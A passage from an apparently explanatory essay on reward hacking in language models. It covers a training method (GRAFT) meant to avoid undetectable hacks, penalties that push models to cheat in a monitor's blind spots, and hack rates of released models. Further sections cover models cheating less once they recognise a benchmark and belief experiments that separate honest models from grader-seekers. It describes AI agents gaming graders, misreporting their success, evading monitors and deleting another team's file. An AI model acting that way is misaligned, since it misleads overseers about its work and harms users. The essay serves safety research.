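| Starting model | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| No countermeasure | Most attempts | 31.2% |
| Penalty for flagged hacks | About 26% | 28.8% |
| GRAFT without routing | About 22% | 19.1% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% | 7.6% |

With the penalty, the model never used the hack that the monitor could detect. A developer who relied on the monitor would have measured a hack rate of 0% when the real rate was about 26%. GRAFT's rate was near zero for all kinds of hack, and its model solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than the starting model did. The version without routing updates both adapters on every attempt and also removes one at the end, but its hack rate was 22%, so removing an adapter is not enough by itself.

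However, hacks of the undetected kinds never became common during GRAFT training. This experiment therefore shows that GRAFT avoided teaching them, but not that it can remove them once the model has learned them.

The LeetCode column comes closer to a test on a new exploit. By the same reasoning as for Khalifa and colleagues' penalty, GRAFT's retained gain is at least 23.6/31.2, or 76%. Part of the gain may come from the anchor environment of honest LeetCode problems, since a model trained only in that environment hard-coded 7.2% of the time. But the version without routing had the same anchor training and hard-coded 19.1% of the time, so routing seems to account for a good part of the gain. The penalty barely reduced hard-coding here, although Khalifa and colleagues found that theirs did. A likely reason is that the penalized model was still learning to cheat in the monitor's blind spot.

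Six toy environments with a 135-million-parameter model give better evidence about removal. In one, the model answers simple questions and earns a bonus for using any of four emphatic words, only three of which the monitor recognizes. Across the six environments, penalties and screening nearly eliminated detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones, while GRAFT left low rates of both. In some of these environments, the model used undetectable hacks throughout training, so GRAFT's success can't be due to the model never finding them. However, GRAFT here included a light penalty during anchor training.

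GRAFT's lead over other methods is less consistent. Inoculation prompting did worse than GRAFT on the original puzzles but matched it when only half of the prompts allowed hacking. On the toy tasks, models trained with GRAFT often did the task itself less well than models trained with a penalty. GRAFT can also fail completely if the model starts hacking in every attempt, because no honest attempts are left to reinforce.

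The largest experiment trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded solutions to command-line tasks. Half of the solutions were hacks, and only a fifth of those hacks were labelled. The models were then tested on 99 new tasks. When the prompt told them to cheat, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of the tasks. Without that prompt, most methods cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, which left little difference to measure. Each method had a single training run, and none of the training was reinforcement learning.

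Cloud and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and used simple rule-based monitors rather than language-model judges. They picked environments where penalties fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. GRAFT still needs someone to recognize some of the hacks. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* (2026) describes an attempt to do without labelled hacks. That attempt suppressed about 63% of the hacking, less than methods that use labels.

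### Published hack rates of released models

Outsiders usually can't compare a released model with a control, and they don't know which exploits its developer trained against. Gray Swan's tracker at least tests models from different developers on the same 25 scenarios. Besides the 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, it gives 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

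*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The benchmark also counts behavior other than tampering with a score. In one run, for example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using.

The published rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so 0.8% could mean that Astra cheated in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Even if a model never cheated in any of 25 randomly chosen scenarios, the Wilson interval for the share of similar scenarios in which it would cheat would run from 0% to about 13%. If scenarios from the same environment always gave the same result, there would be only 11 independent cases, and the upper limit would be about 26%.

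Rates also depend on the test and on who counts the cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language-model monitor to detect cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and warns that the results are lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. All five models tested, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Data from real use avoid the artificial setting of a test. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them.

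A more capable model may also cheat less on a fixed set of tasks because it can solve more of them honestly. Its cheating rate could rise again on harder tasks.

### Models that respond to the grader

Some models behave differently when they know they are being tested. peralice took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This is one task in a tentative experiment, but it shows that a low rate in a recognizable test may not carry over to ordinary work.

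*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) starts from the fact that a model can produce the right output for the wrong reason. A model that does what its developers intend and one that does whatever the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. A hack rate measured under such a grader can't distinguish the two models, however many attempts it covers.

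Their solution is to change what the model believes about the grader. They fine-tune two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then face a programming task they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a model might recognize a claim in the prompt as a test.

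| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks honest in one column and very dishonest in the other, although the two copies differ only in what they learned about what the grader and the leadership prefer. These versions came from a training run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The increase over training also varied between evaluations, and vigji looked for it in Olmo 3 but didn't find it. But Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to hack. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

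Training against known exploits could therefore lower a model's hack rate by teaching it that graders now punish those exploits. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, this risk grows with varied training. Developers could usefully supplement a released model's published hack rate with a belief experiment on that model.

### What a low rate shows when the training exploits are secret

A lower published rate helps someone choosing an agent for similar work, but it doesn't show why the model cheats less. OpenAI may have given Astra a general reluctance to cheat, or it may have trained Astra against exploits much like those in the 25 scenarios.

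Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but developers may still have trained against the same exploits in other tasks. To calculate a retained gain, outsiders would need to know which exploit families training included and the hack rate of a comparable model trained without the countermeasure.

Developers could help by listing the exploit families they trained against, or by leaving one family out of training and publishing the hack rate on it. Independent testers can make some progress without that help by building scenarios around exploits discovered after a model's release and reporting those results separately. If Astra's rate stayed near 0.8% on such scenarios, that would be much better evidence that it avoids reward hacking in general than another low score on familiar exploits.
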